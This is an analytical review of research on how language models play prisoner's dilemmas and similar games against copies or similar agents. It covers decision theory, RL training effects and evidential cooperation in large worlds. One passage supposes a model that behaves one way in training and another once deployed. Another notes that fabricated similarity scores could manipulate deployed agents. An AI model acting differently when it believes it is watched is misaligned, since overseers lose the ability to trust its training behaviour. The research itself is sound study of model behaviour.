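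| A different model weighing the same argument | Cooperate if $\Delta$ exceeds one half | Unclear, since it depends on whether the two count as running the same procedure |

A model that follows FDT might reliably cooperate with its copies but still defect against another company's model, because it treats the two of them as running different procedures. Suppose a reasoner is 90% confident that its counterpart rejects CDT, but only 60% confident that such a counterpart would treat the two of them as running the same procedure. Then $\Delta$ is at most $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, even if the link is otherwise perfect. DTBench can't be used to estimate the second probability, because its questions are about faithful predictions and copies or near-copies.

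*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* offers a little evidence about whether models respond to the strength of a link. It describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took one box in Newcomb's problem. The six that answered a question about the smoking lesion all chose to smoke. The author then asked whether they would change their answer to Newcomb's problem if the opaque box could hold only \$1,001 instead of \$1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time, calculated that one box was worth about \$991 and both boxes about \$1,010, and switched to taking both. Kimi K2.5 also switched. Grok 4 calculated similar figures but still took one box.

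The test's author considers Grok's answer more principled. But EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes here, because leaving the \$1,000 to gain one dollar is worthwhile only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Taking one box anyway suggests that a model has learned "take one box" as a rule. A model with a similar rule about cooperating with "models like me" might cooperate when similarity is far below the threshold, or defect when it is far above, depending on which models it counts as like itself.

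### Why training against copies can teach defection

After learning to predict text, most current models go through reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt tasks and makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. There is a theoretical reason to expect this to favour CDT. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied a family of simple learning algorithms in problems where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on its act. They proved that these algorithms can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose acts are still the best available once the predictor or the copy has responded to that policy. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. (In some other problems, no ratifiable policy is stable and the algorithm never settles on anything.)

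A common method for training language models has the same tendency. The developer samples a group of attempts at one prompt, scores each, and reinforces each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. Suppose the prompt is a twin prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. These are the standard payoffs minus one point each, so the threshold for $\Delta$ is still one half. The developer samples 16 attempts and scores each by its average payoff against the other 15.

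| Attempts that cooperate | Score of a cooperator | Score of a defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In any mixed group, a defector scores 1.13 points more than a cooperator, so training makes defection more likely and the average score falls from 1 towards 0. The method doesn't correct for this because it never compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors. If all 16 attempts make the same choice, they all score exactly the average and none is reinforced.

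Each attempt is sampled independently with the same fixed probability of cooperating, so one attempt's choice gives no evidence about the others'. Training therefore compares cooperating and defecting just as CDT does. It would still drift towards defection if the average score were not subtracted, though with more noise, because defectors would outscore cooperators either way.

The effect would reverse if each attempt were scored on both players' combined points, because switching from defecting to cooperating would then add a point whatever the other player did. Developers who train teams of agents on a common task probably use a similar rule. Selecting between whole models, by keeping those whose copies do best against each other, can also favour cooperation.

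### The Kimi K2.6 experiment

It is therefore not very surprising that reinforcement learning can teach a model to defect against its copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment that tested whether this training would also change the model's views on decision theory in general.

The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts they had written. Each described a one-shot dilemma in which Kimi's opponent was a copy of itself reading the same text. In one, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. None of the prompts contained words like "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway. The experimenters used the group-relative scoring method just described, with 16 attempts per prompt,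 but in some prompts defecting alone scored 10 instead of 2. Training converged after 70 steps.

At the first training step, in one attempt at the market-stall prompt, the model began with the dominance argument for slashing prices. It then went back and forth at length over what it meant for the other vendor to be the same model, mentioned Hofstadter and superrationality, and kept its price unchanged. Training made such attempts less likely.

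The training also changed Kimi's answers to questions outside the game. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the model was 3.4 times as likely to answer CDT after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither theory to CDT. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. A split this lopsided would occur by chance only about five times in a million.

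Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract. So Kimi had learned something broader than how to play the game it trained on. It also hadn't become noticeably worse at decision theory, since it still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly.

However, the new attitude depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 after. But it never said yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. Its reasoning suggests that mentioning the forum was enough to bring back the arguments for cooperating.

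The experimenters designed a very simple environment so that any effect would be easy to detect, and they note that developers are unlikely to train real products on undisguised twin prisoner's dilemmas. Developers may do far more multi-agent training than this, but the pressure towards causal reasoning could be much weaker and noisier in ordinary tasks. A developer might also be able to undo the change easily by training for the attitudes it wants. The experiment gives no estimate of how large the effect is in practice.

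It is also debatable whether Kimi was learning CDT or just what scores well. Some readers argued that FDT would recommend defecting here too, because an attempt can beat the group average only by defecting. A comment on Redwood Research's blog makes a related point about reinforcement learning in general. A model that knows it is in training could reason that its actions are not evidence about what its copies do, but that they would be once it is in use. Such a model could defect throughout training and still cooperate afterwards. The shift in Kimi's abstract opinions is some evidence that it was not just learning what scores well, since a model doing only that would have had no reason to change them.

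More capable models lean towards EDT, which is surprising if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT, since they have generally had more of it. One of DTBench's developers takes this as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much multi-agent training of the relevant kind. If so, the trend towards EDT could stop or reverse when they do, and a reasoner shouldn't assume that a counterpart released next year will share the attitudes of this year's models.

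### Whether stated theory predicts play

The Kimi experiment shows that changing how a model plays can change the decision theory it states. To estimate $e$, a reasoner needs to do the reverse and infer how a model will play from the theory it states, but there is little evidence to support that inference.

In 100 of the 102 transcripts, Mythos 5's answer matched what it took FDT to recommend. But these were test questions, and the model sometimes recognised them as such. In the blackmail case, it identified the paper the problem came from, recalled that the paper favours refusing, and noted that this was the expected answer. Anthropic accepts that awareness of being tested may explain part of the result. Direct questions about FDT have a similar problem, because the people who ask them mostly like FDT.

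How models play doesn't obviously match the decision theory they name. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defect in ordinary single-round dilemmas, and GPT 5.4 mini does so even at a reported similarity of 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, names FDT every time. These results come from different models in different settings, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to infer how a model will play from the theory it names.

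A developer can't infer a model's decision theory from defection either. Suppose a model that follows EDT faces its exact copy and considers every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely. The variance of that rate is $1/12$, and the variance of the model's own act is $1/4$, so $\Delta$ is one third. At the standard payoffs the model should defect, as a causal reasoner would. A developer would have to raise the value of cooperation to tell the two apart. If the other player gained ten times what the cooperator gave up, the evidential model would cooperate and the causal one would still defect.

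A statement that nearly every model makes also can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose 60% of the models a reasoner might meet would act on a non-causal theory, and every model, causal or not, names FDT when asked. Hearing a counterpart name FDT then leaves the reasoner's estimate that it would act on a non-causal theory at 60%. If only half of the models that act causally named FDT, the estimate would rise to 75%. Even then, $\Delta$ could be at most 0.75, and it would exceed one half only if the link to a non-causal counterpart were stronger than two thirds.

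## What models do when told how similar the other player is

A model's stated decision theory poorly predicts how it plays, so several groups of researchers have put models in the prisoner's dilemma and recorded their choices. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline in which models had no information about how alike the players were. The models played four social dilemmas, including the one-shot prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs, with instructions to maximise their own points. The newer models almost always defected, and in most cases they did so in every game.

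GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, was the exception and cooperated about half the time. It doesn't seem to have done so on principle, because in some answers it recognised that one act was dominant and still randomised to stay unpredictable. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason at length were the least cooperative, but here the non-reasoning models defected too. Averaged over the four games, the players captured only about 7% of the gains available from full cooperation.

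Models cooperate so rarely without a similarity score that any cooperation that appears once researchers add one is probably due to the score or to how they present it.

### Eleven levels of similarity

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs, and told them that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt defined this as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. It also said that each agent was still trying to maximise its own points, and that the other agent could see the same information. At each level, each model was asked ten times for its probability of cooperating. The percentages at this stage were made up.

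| Model | Cooperation as the reported score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
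| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. The evidential threshold is 50% if the score is a similarity value and 75% if it is a match probability. The prompt leaves both readings open, so the models behaved roughly as EDT recommends.

Ten answers per level is a small sample. A model that defects in all ten could still have a true cooperation rate of about 25%, and Claude Haiku's 70% peak has a standard error of around 15 percentage points. Some results are firmer. GPT 5.4 mini defected in all 110 answers across the eleven levels, and Claude Haiku's fall from 70% to zero is too large to be chance.

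All nine models are smaller or older than the strongest models of December 2026. Kundu and colleagues chose them partly to keep costs down, and ran them at low reasoning effort where they could control it.

The reported similarity score can also differ greatly from how often the models actually agree. When the prompt doesn't mention similarity, the eight newer models all defect, so every pair makes the same choice. When it reports 100% similarity, six of them cooperate and two defect, so agreement falls to 16 of the 28 possible pairs of different models, or 57%.

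### What the models wrote before choosing

When told that the other player was 100% similar, GPT 5.4 mini explained its choice with the dominance argument and added that the other player would reason the same way, so both would defect. This is very close to Lewis's position.

Claude Haiku made the same argument at 100% similarity. At 80%, one answer repeated the dominance argument, while another calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. Perhaps the model treats "80% similar" as a probability to calculate with, but takes "100% similar" to mean that the players are identical and will both see that defecting is dominant. This might explain why its cooperation rises and then collapses, but it is a guess, because Kundu and colleagues quote only a few answers.

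The values 1.6 and 1.4 come from treating the score as the probability that both players make the same choice. Most of the models that calculated payoffs treated it as a similarity value instead, and assumed that an unlinked player, whose choice doesn't depend on theirs, defects. At a score of 40%, Qwen used this assumption to value cooperating at 0.8 points and defecting at 1.0. It calculated that the threshold for cooperating was 50%, and defected. At 60%, Gemini showed that cooperating was 0.2 points better whatever an unlinked player would do.

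At a score of exactly 50%, cooperating and defecting have the same expected value. Kimi defected in one answer, because defecting has the higher minimum payoff and is safer if the score is slightly wrong. In another, it noted that both acts were worth $1 + p$, where $p$ was the chance that an unlinked player cooperates, and decided to cooperate to make $p$ as large as possible. But an unlinked player's choice is supposed to be independent of Kimi's. If Kimi could raise $p$ by cooperating, the two players would be fully linked, and by the same argument Kimi should cooperate even at a score of 0%.

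Kundu and colleagues also had another model search all the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important for every model at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' combined points was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became steadily more common as the similarity score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. So the models don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness, which wouldn't have required a similarity score. But written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what produced a choice, so it also helps to check whether the choices change when the argument for cooperating changes.

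### Changing the payoffs, the effort and the wording

Kundu and colleagues first multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10, which doesn't change the evidential threshold. This made no real difference to the models' choices. They then ran versions with a larger benefit from cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 20% and 10%. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once the similarity score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

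This is the best evidence that some models weigh the other player's similarity against the stakes. A model that had only learned to cooperate when it sees a high percentage would have no reason to switch at a lower one. A model that becomes more generous when there is more to gain would also have cooperated more, but its switching point would have landed so near the calculated threshold only by coincidence. GPT 5.4 mini again defected throughout, and Claude Haiku cooperated more at lower scores but still stopped cooperating at very high ones.

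In another version, the prompt only ranked the four outcomes from best to worst for each player. Many different payoffs fit the same ranking, so a ranking alone doesn't determine a threshold. The models made up payoffs, usually the standard ones or a scaled version of them, and then reasoned as before. Their choices followed the same pattern, but they cooperated less at the similarity scores where they were switching between defecting and cooperating.

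With little reasoning, Gemini's cooperation rose gradually over a range of scores. At the highest reasoning setting, it defected below 50% and cooperated above it, which matches the calculation for a similarity value. The gradual rise therefore seems to come from Gemini reaching different answers on different attempts when it reasons only briefly, rather than from deliberate hedging.

Some models behaved differently when the same degree of similarity was worded differently, which no calculation can justify. Kundu and colleagues replaced "70% similar", for example, with "30% different" or "30% dissimilar". Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

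In another test, the researchers told the models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated anyway. Kundu and colleagues suggest that being told an assessment exists may itself affect behaviour. Cooperating may also have been reasonable, because a model that considers every score from 0% to 100% equally likely should act as if the score were 50%. At that score, which is exactly the threshold, cooperating is no worse than defecting. But this doesn't explain why a model would prefer to cooperate.

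### What a score of zero means

In the prisoner's dilemma, a score of 0% leads to defection whether it means the two choices are independent or always opposite. The game of chicken distinguishes these two meanings. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

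Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate for independent players. With almost any score, they swerved more often, usually every time. But at a score of 0%, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time, and Gemma never did. Kundu and colleagues found the models reasoning that a completely different player won't choose the same act, so it is safe to go straight.

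That treats a score of 0% as perfect negative correlation, with $\Delta$ equal to −1. If the score only means that the players are unrelated, the model is taking a serious risk. If two Gemma agents were both told they were 0% similar, both would go straight and crash, because each would expect the other to do the opposite.

Similarity scores had a weaker effect in the same direction in the stag hunt. Most models already hunted the stag without a score, so high scores could change little, but low scores made them less likely to hunt it. In the traveler's dilemma, where sellers gain by undercutting each other slightly, DeepSeek mostly defected even at 100% similarity, where the case for cooperating is strongest. Evidently, a model that does well in the simplest game won't necessarily do well in every other one.

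### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score can support cooperation only if it is evidence about the other player's choice. To see whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment and told the models where the score came from. They named one of ten sources, described it in detail with examples, and asked the models to think hard about its relevance. Seven of the sources were published benchmarks, on subjects from moral dilemmas to career interests. The eighth was the researchers' own measure, based on the dilemma itself.

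The last two similarity scores were random. For one of them, an outside process tossed a coin 100 times for each agent, regardless of what the agent said. The score was the share of tosses on which the two sequences matched, so it had no bearing on how the two models reason.

The models behaved about the same whether the similarity score came from decision theory questions or from a questionnaire about whether they would like to drive a bus. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the coin and die scores as noise, and even these two cooperated roughly 25% and 67% of the time when those scores reached 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to random scores much as they did to the others. Kundu and colleagues compare this with a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

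(Claude Haiku also stopped behaving oddly at high scores. Once the prompt named any source, its cooperation rose with the score and was generally high from 60% upwards. This fits the guess that a bare "100% similar" had sounded to it like a statement of identity, since a score from a test is more obviously a measurement.)

The models' error is partly understandable. After describing the coin tosses, the prompt still included a statement that the other agent's decision-making was, say, 90% similar to theirs, and presented this figure as a measure of how similarly the two reasoned. A model could have trusted that statement and assumed that the researchers had some reason for it. But the prompt also included an instruction to judge the source, and a careful reader would have noticed that the coin tosses didn't support the statement. Two fair coins should match about half the time, so a score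 of 100% would suggest that something was wrong with the coins but still wouldn't reveal anything about the players.

Taken with the payoff results, this suggests that several models do the evidential calculation quite well but accept its inputs uncritically. They treat the reported score as the strength of the link between the two players' choices, compare it with the stakes and choose accordingly. Most of them don't check whether the score justifies this use. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score without real evidence behind it may work only as "a persuasive label".

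An agent that intends to defect can exploit this by convincing Gemini that the two of them are 90% similar, raising its own payoff from 1 to 3. Kundu and colleagues note that someone could use fabricated similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents.

### Playing with measured scores

Kundu and colleagues used invented similarity scores until their last experiment. In that experiment, five models played each other in the prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were on one of four benchmarks. The scores were either agreement rates calculated by the researchers or the models' own ratings of each other.

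The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Benchmark | Researchers' score | Rating from answers and explanations | Rating from answers only | Rating from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
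| TRAIT (personality) | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| MoralChoice | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |

On the expert exam, where agreement was low, the players almost always defected after seeing the researchers' similarity scores. When they saw the models' own ratings for the same exam, which were much higher, they recovered more than half of the possible gain. The two cases used the same models and the same game, and differed only in how the score was produced.

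The percentages also don't show which models cooperated with which. Each act of cooperation in the standard matrix adds 1 point to the players' total, so the share of the gain achieved equals the share of decisions that were cooperative. One of the five models, GPT 5.4 mini, never cooperated at any score in the earlier experiment. If it never cooperated here either, the group could achieve at most 80% of the gain.

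The group reached exactly that figure when models rated each other's explanations on the personality test. On that assumption, the other four models cooperated every time, even against GPT 5.4 mini, which scored 3 points against each of them while they scored nothing. It had been rated very similar to them, but it wasn't similar at all for this decision, since it would have defected whatever they did and the true $\Delta$ was zero. The models made the most mistakes of this kind in this condition, even though it was the most successful in the experiment by the usual measure of welfare.

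Kundu and colleagues compare their results with other ways of getting models to cooperate, which Tewolde and colleagues had tested:

| Method | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Contracts that reward or penalise particular acts | 80% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners who can see each other's records | 23% to 32% |

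The better similarity scores achieved over 70%, but comparing this with the figures for the other methods makes similarity scores look more competitive than they are. Their figures come only from the prisoner's dilemma, where Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best, while the figures for the other methods are averages over four games. The other methods also give a player some protection against a model like GPT 5.4 mini. A contract can make defecting unprofitable, and in a repeated game a player can stop cooperating after the first loss. A player relying on a similarity score has no such protection if the score is wrong.

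### A copy, a stranger and a name

A developer could tell a model that it is playing a copy of itself instead of giving it a similarity score. The model then learns both who the other player is and how likely that player is to choose the same act. Under EDT, only that likelihood matters. But a model might also cooperate with its copies out of something more like loyalty, in which case the other player's identity would matter on its own.

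In a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This is what EDT recommends, and it is good news for cooperation between models from different companies, because they don't need to share a name.

The finding is compatible with the results on coin tosses. Za and colleagues show that models respond to correlation rather than identity, and Kundu and colleagues show that many models will infer a correlation from very poor evidence.

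When a model is told only the other player's name, it has to estimate the correlation itself, and the effects are much less consistent. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. For each point contributed, a player therefore lost 0.2 points on balance and the other player gained 0.8. In a single round, a selfish evidential reasoner should contribute if $\Delta$ exceeds one quarter.

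The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In half the games, they told each model only that it was playing another AI agent. In the other half, they falsely named the model itself as its opponent. They also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own payoff.

When both models had selfish instructions, hearing their own name *raised* their average contributions by between 2.0 and 3.3 points out of 10. When both had collective instructions, it *lowered* them by between 0.4 and 2.8 points. (One sentence in the paper describes a fall for the selfish pairs too, but its table of results shows the increase.)

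An evidential reasoner might well behave like the selfish pairs, since it has more reason to contribute when facing a copy than when facing a stranger. The fall in contributions among the collective pairs is harder to explain. A player that values the other's points as much as its own already has enough reason to contribute, and learning that its opponent is a copy shouldn't remove that reason. The player may have become suspicious, or expected worse behaviour from a model with its own name than from an unnamed one.

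The effect was also fragile. In the first study, the researchers repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the reminders with apparent exasperation. In a second study, they reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons. The effect on selfish pairs shrank to less than 0.7 points for every model, and it reversed for Llama and Qwen. These models are old by late-2026 standards. They also had twenty rounds to play, which gave them ordinary reasons to build trust. Llama's contributions often dropped sharply towards the end, and Qwen defected in the last round, which suggests that their earlier generosity depended partly on there being more rounds to come.

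Model-family labels can harm cooperation even when agents have nothing to gain by defecting. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested groups of nine to twenty-five agents, drawn from up to five families of open-weight models, in games that rewarded only cooperation. When agents could see one another's model family, they preferred to deal with agents that had the same label, although the task gave them no reason to. Groups with visible labels took 30% more rounds on average to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

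This may be consistent with the results of Za and colleagues. A model with explicit information about correlation may use that and ignore the name. If it has only a name, it may treat the name as a rough sign of correlation, even in tasks where correlation is irrelevant. Developers who want models from different companies to cooperate therefore have a reason to give each model good evidence about how the other decides and to leave out who made it.

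### Working out similarity from behaviour

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues tested in 2026 had to judge how similar the other player was from past play, either with each other or against the same scripted opponents. They were not told the other player's name or given a similarity score. The agents cooperated stably, which Meulemans and colleagues explain in evidential terms. On their account, while an agent is planning, its decision to cooperate predicts a similar decision by a partner that behaves like it.

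The main weakness of a reported similarity score is that an agent has to trust a number of unknown origin. An agent with the other player's full record has less need to do so, because it can check whether the two behave alike. The four models that cooperated with GPT 5.4 mini would have had reason to expect defection if they had seen a record of it defecting in every game.

Cooperation after a history of direct play is weaker evidence of similarity reasoning than it may seem, because models also cooperate in repeated games for other reasons. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested achieved 59% of the possible gain through repetition alone, and their reasoning often mentioned trust and their influence on the other player's later moves. Games against scripted opponents are more informative because they rule out trust and retaliation between the two agents.

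An agent can also learn more from a full record than how similar the other player is. Kundu and colleagues gave their players only a single number so that they couldn't use the details behind it to infer more about the other player. An agent that sees those details may be able to predict the other's next move outright. Its own choice would then give it no further evidence about that move, and EDT would recommend defecting even though the two players are similar.

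## From one counterpart to many, and the effect on third parties

A widely used model makes the same kind of decision in thousands of places at once, and other models that reason similarly make it too. Each choice the model makes is some evidence about all these other decisions, so an evidential reasoner has to consider many weak correlations as well as the correlation with its immediate counterpart. It may also have to consider people who aren't players, such as customers who pay more when two sellers each decide not to undercut the other.

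### Three players and a shared pot

Kundu and colleagues' experiments included a three-player public goods game. Each player has 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally, so each contributed point gives every player half a point, including the contributor. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if nobody does.

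On balance, a contributor loses half a point and gives half a point to each of the other two. Let $b$ be the reasoner's similarity value for each of the others. If the reasoner contributes, it should expect $2b$ more contributions from the others than if it keeps its point, and each is worth half a point to it. EDT recommends contributing when

$$2b \times \tfrac{1}{2} > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

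This is also the threshold in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but only because of the numbers in this particular game. With $n$ players and a pot that grows by a factor $\alpha$, the condition is

$$b > \frac{n - \alpha}{\alpha(n-1)}$$

For a factor of 3/2, the threshold rises from one third with two players to one half with three and about 0.65 with twenty. Cooperation gets harder because each contribution is split among more players.

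The opposite happens when help reaches everyone in full. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts Hofstadter's experiment into a game for twenty people. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen \$2, and anyone who defects gets \$5. A cooperator can gain $19 \times \$2 = \$38$ from the others, so $\Delta$ only has to exceed 5/38, or about 13%. With a thousand players, it would only have to exceed about 0.25%.

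The models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated less in the three-player game than in the prisoner's dilemma, although the threshold is the same in both games. Gemini still contributed at high rates once the reported similarity reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku stopped contributing altogether.

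In this game each contribution pays half a point regardless of the others, so an evidential reasoner needs only the expected number of contributors. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a 50% similarity to each of two players gives only a 25% chance that both will follow, which would matter if the pot paid out only when everyone contributed. The 25% figure also assumes that the two players follow independently, but players who reason alike would tend to follow together. Their explanation also can't account for the low rates at 100% similarity, where both players are certain to follow.

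The theory's general guarantee does weaken as the number of players grows. With two players, an equilibrium falls short of the best shared payoff by at most $R(1-b)$, where $R$ is the range of a player's payoffs. With $n$ equally similar players, the limit becomes

$$R\,(1 - b^{\,n-1})$$

because $b^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the others join a switch to the best strategy, and the proof assumes the worst whenever anyone doesn't. At $b = 0.9$, the possible shortfall is 10% of $R$ with two players, 19% with three and 86% with twenty. To get it back down to 10% with twenty players, $b$ would have to be about 0.994.

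This is a worst case, and actual equilibria can be much better. In the three-player game $R$ is 1.5, so at $b = 0.9$ the theorem guarantees each player about 1.2 points. But each player gets the full 1.5, because everyone contributing is the only equilibrium when $b$ is above one half.

### Cooperation across a very large universe

If the correlation needed to justify cooperating can fall as the number of players rises, a very weak correlation between their decisions might be enough when there are enough players. Oesterheld applies this to the whole universe, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Many physical theories imply a universe large enough to contain vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members presumably think about problems like this one much as we do.

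Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and its own world has little suffering left. It can reduce suffering slightly further, which it values at 1, or create something that agents elsewhere with other values would value at 100. In a distant world, an agent that cares mostly about art already has plenty of art and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help other values is evidence that the second will too. Both would then get more of what they want, though neither will learn that the other exists.

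The links can be weak and rare. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no link to us at all. If cooperating makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, we should still expect 10 million more cooperators. This isn't a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward, because if those agents decide mostly independently of one another, the total is very likely to be close to 10 million. (A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* adds that linked agents will tend to have the same biases. If one is wrong about what helps, many of the others probably are too.)

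An agent can't use this reasoning to exempt itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the best rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has a reason to adopt that rule. Other players might share the reasoning behind it, but a player called Dana who reasoned the same way would exempt Dana.

Some correlations could be negative, so that cooperating makes other agents more likely to defect. Oesterheld argues that the total effect of these must be small. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. Among $n$ agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than $-1/(4(n-1))$, which is close to zero when $n$ is large.

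Oesterheld doesn't think the argument makes much difference on Earth, where there are fewer agents and we usually have better evidence about what they will do. The argument also matters little to an agent that cares only about its own points, because that agent gains nothing from what happens in distant places.

### What the agents would agree to

Agents willing to compromise still have to settle on the same compromise without communicating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem among agents of different types, where a type is a set of values and circumstances. It shows that the agents can achieve all the possible gains only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. To choose the weights, the paper suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each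 would get without a deal. This solution rests on plausible axioms, so agents who can't communicate might all arrive at it.

Whether a compromise is worthwhile for an agent of type $t$ depends on which types it expects the others to be. Let $p(t' \mid t)$ be the probability it gives to another agent's being of type $t'$. Let $G_{t'}$ be what it gains when an agent of that type compromises, and $L$ what it loses when an agent of its own type does. In a large universe, the compromise pays if

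$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\, G_{t'} \;\ge\; p(t \mid t)\, L$$

The loss is multiplied as well as the gain, because if the agent gives up resources to help other values, so do all the agents who share its values and reason as it does. With two equally common types, the benefit of help must be at least as large as the loss to the helper. If 95% of the agents share the reasoner's values, the benefit must be at least 19 times the loss, and if all of them do, no trade is possible.

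The gains can shrink faster than the number of trading partners. In one of Treutlein's examples, the value of spending on a goal grows with the square root of the amount spent. Working this out for two types in symmetrical positions gives the following results.

| Probability that another agent has the other values | Share of resources to spend on those values | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
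| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Treutlein calls this a "double decrease" because there are fewer agents of the other type to gain from, and each of them gives less. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of spending.

### When linked agents want the same things

A similar condition covers a reasoner that cares to different degrees about different players. Suppose players are randomly matched in a huge number of prisoner's dilemmas, and each can give up 1 point to give its partner $k$ points. For each player, let $C$ be the decision correlation between the reasoner's choice and that player's, and let $K$ be how much the reasoner values that player's points compared with its own.

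If the reasoner cooperates, the fraction of players who cooperate rises by the average of $C$, written $E[C]$. Their help goes to random partners, whose points the reasoner values at $E[K]$ on average. But the players who give up points are the ones linked to the reasoner, so it has to weight each player's loss by both $C$ and $K$. It should cooperate when

$$k\,E[C]\,E[K] > E[CK]$$

If the strength of the link is independent of how much the reasoner cares about a player, $E[CK]$ equals $E[C]\,E[K]$, and the condition reduces to $k > 1$. Help is then worth giving whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses, however weak the average link. The condition becomes much stricter if the reasoner is linked mainly to players it cares about.

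Suppose the reasoner values the points of 10% of players at 0.9 and those of the other 90% at 0.1, so that $E[K]$ is 0.18. In both rows below, the average link is 0.02 and helping gives twice as many points as the helper loses.

| Who is linked to the reasoner | Benefit, $2\,E[C]\,E[K]$ | Loss, $E[CK]$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.0036 | Cooperate |
| Only the 10% it cares about most, at 0.2 | 0.0072 | 0.0180 | Defect |

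In the second row, help would have to be worth more than five times the points the helper gives up. The reasoner's cooperation would mostly move points from players it cares about to players it doesn't.

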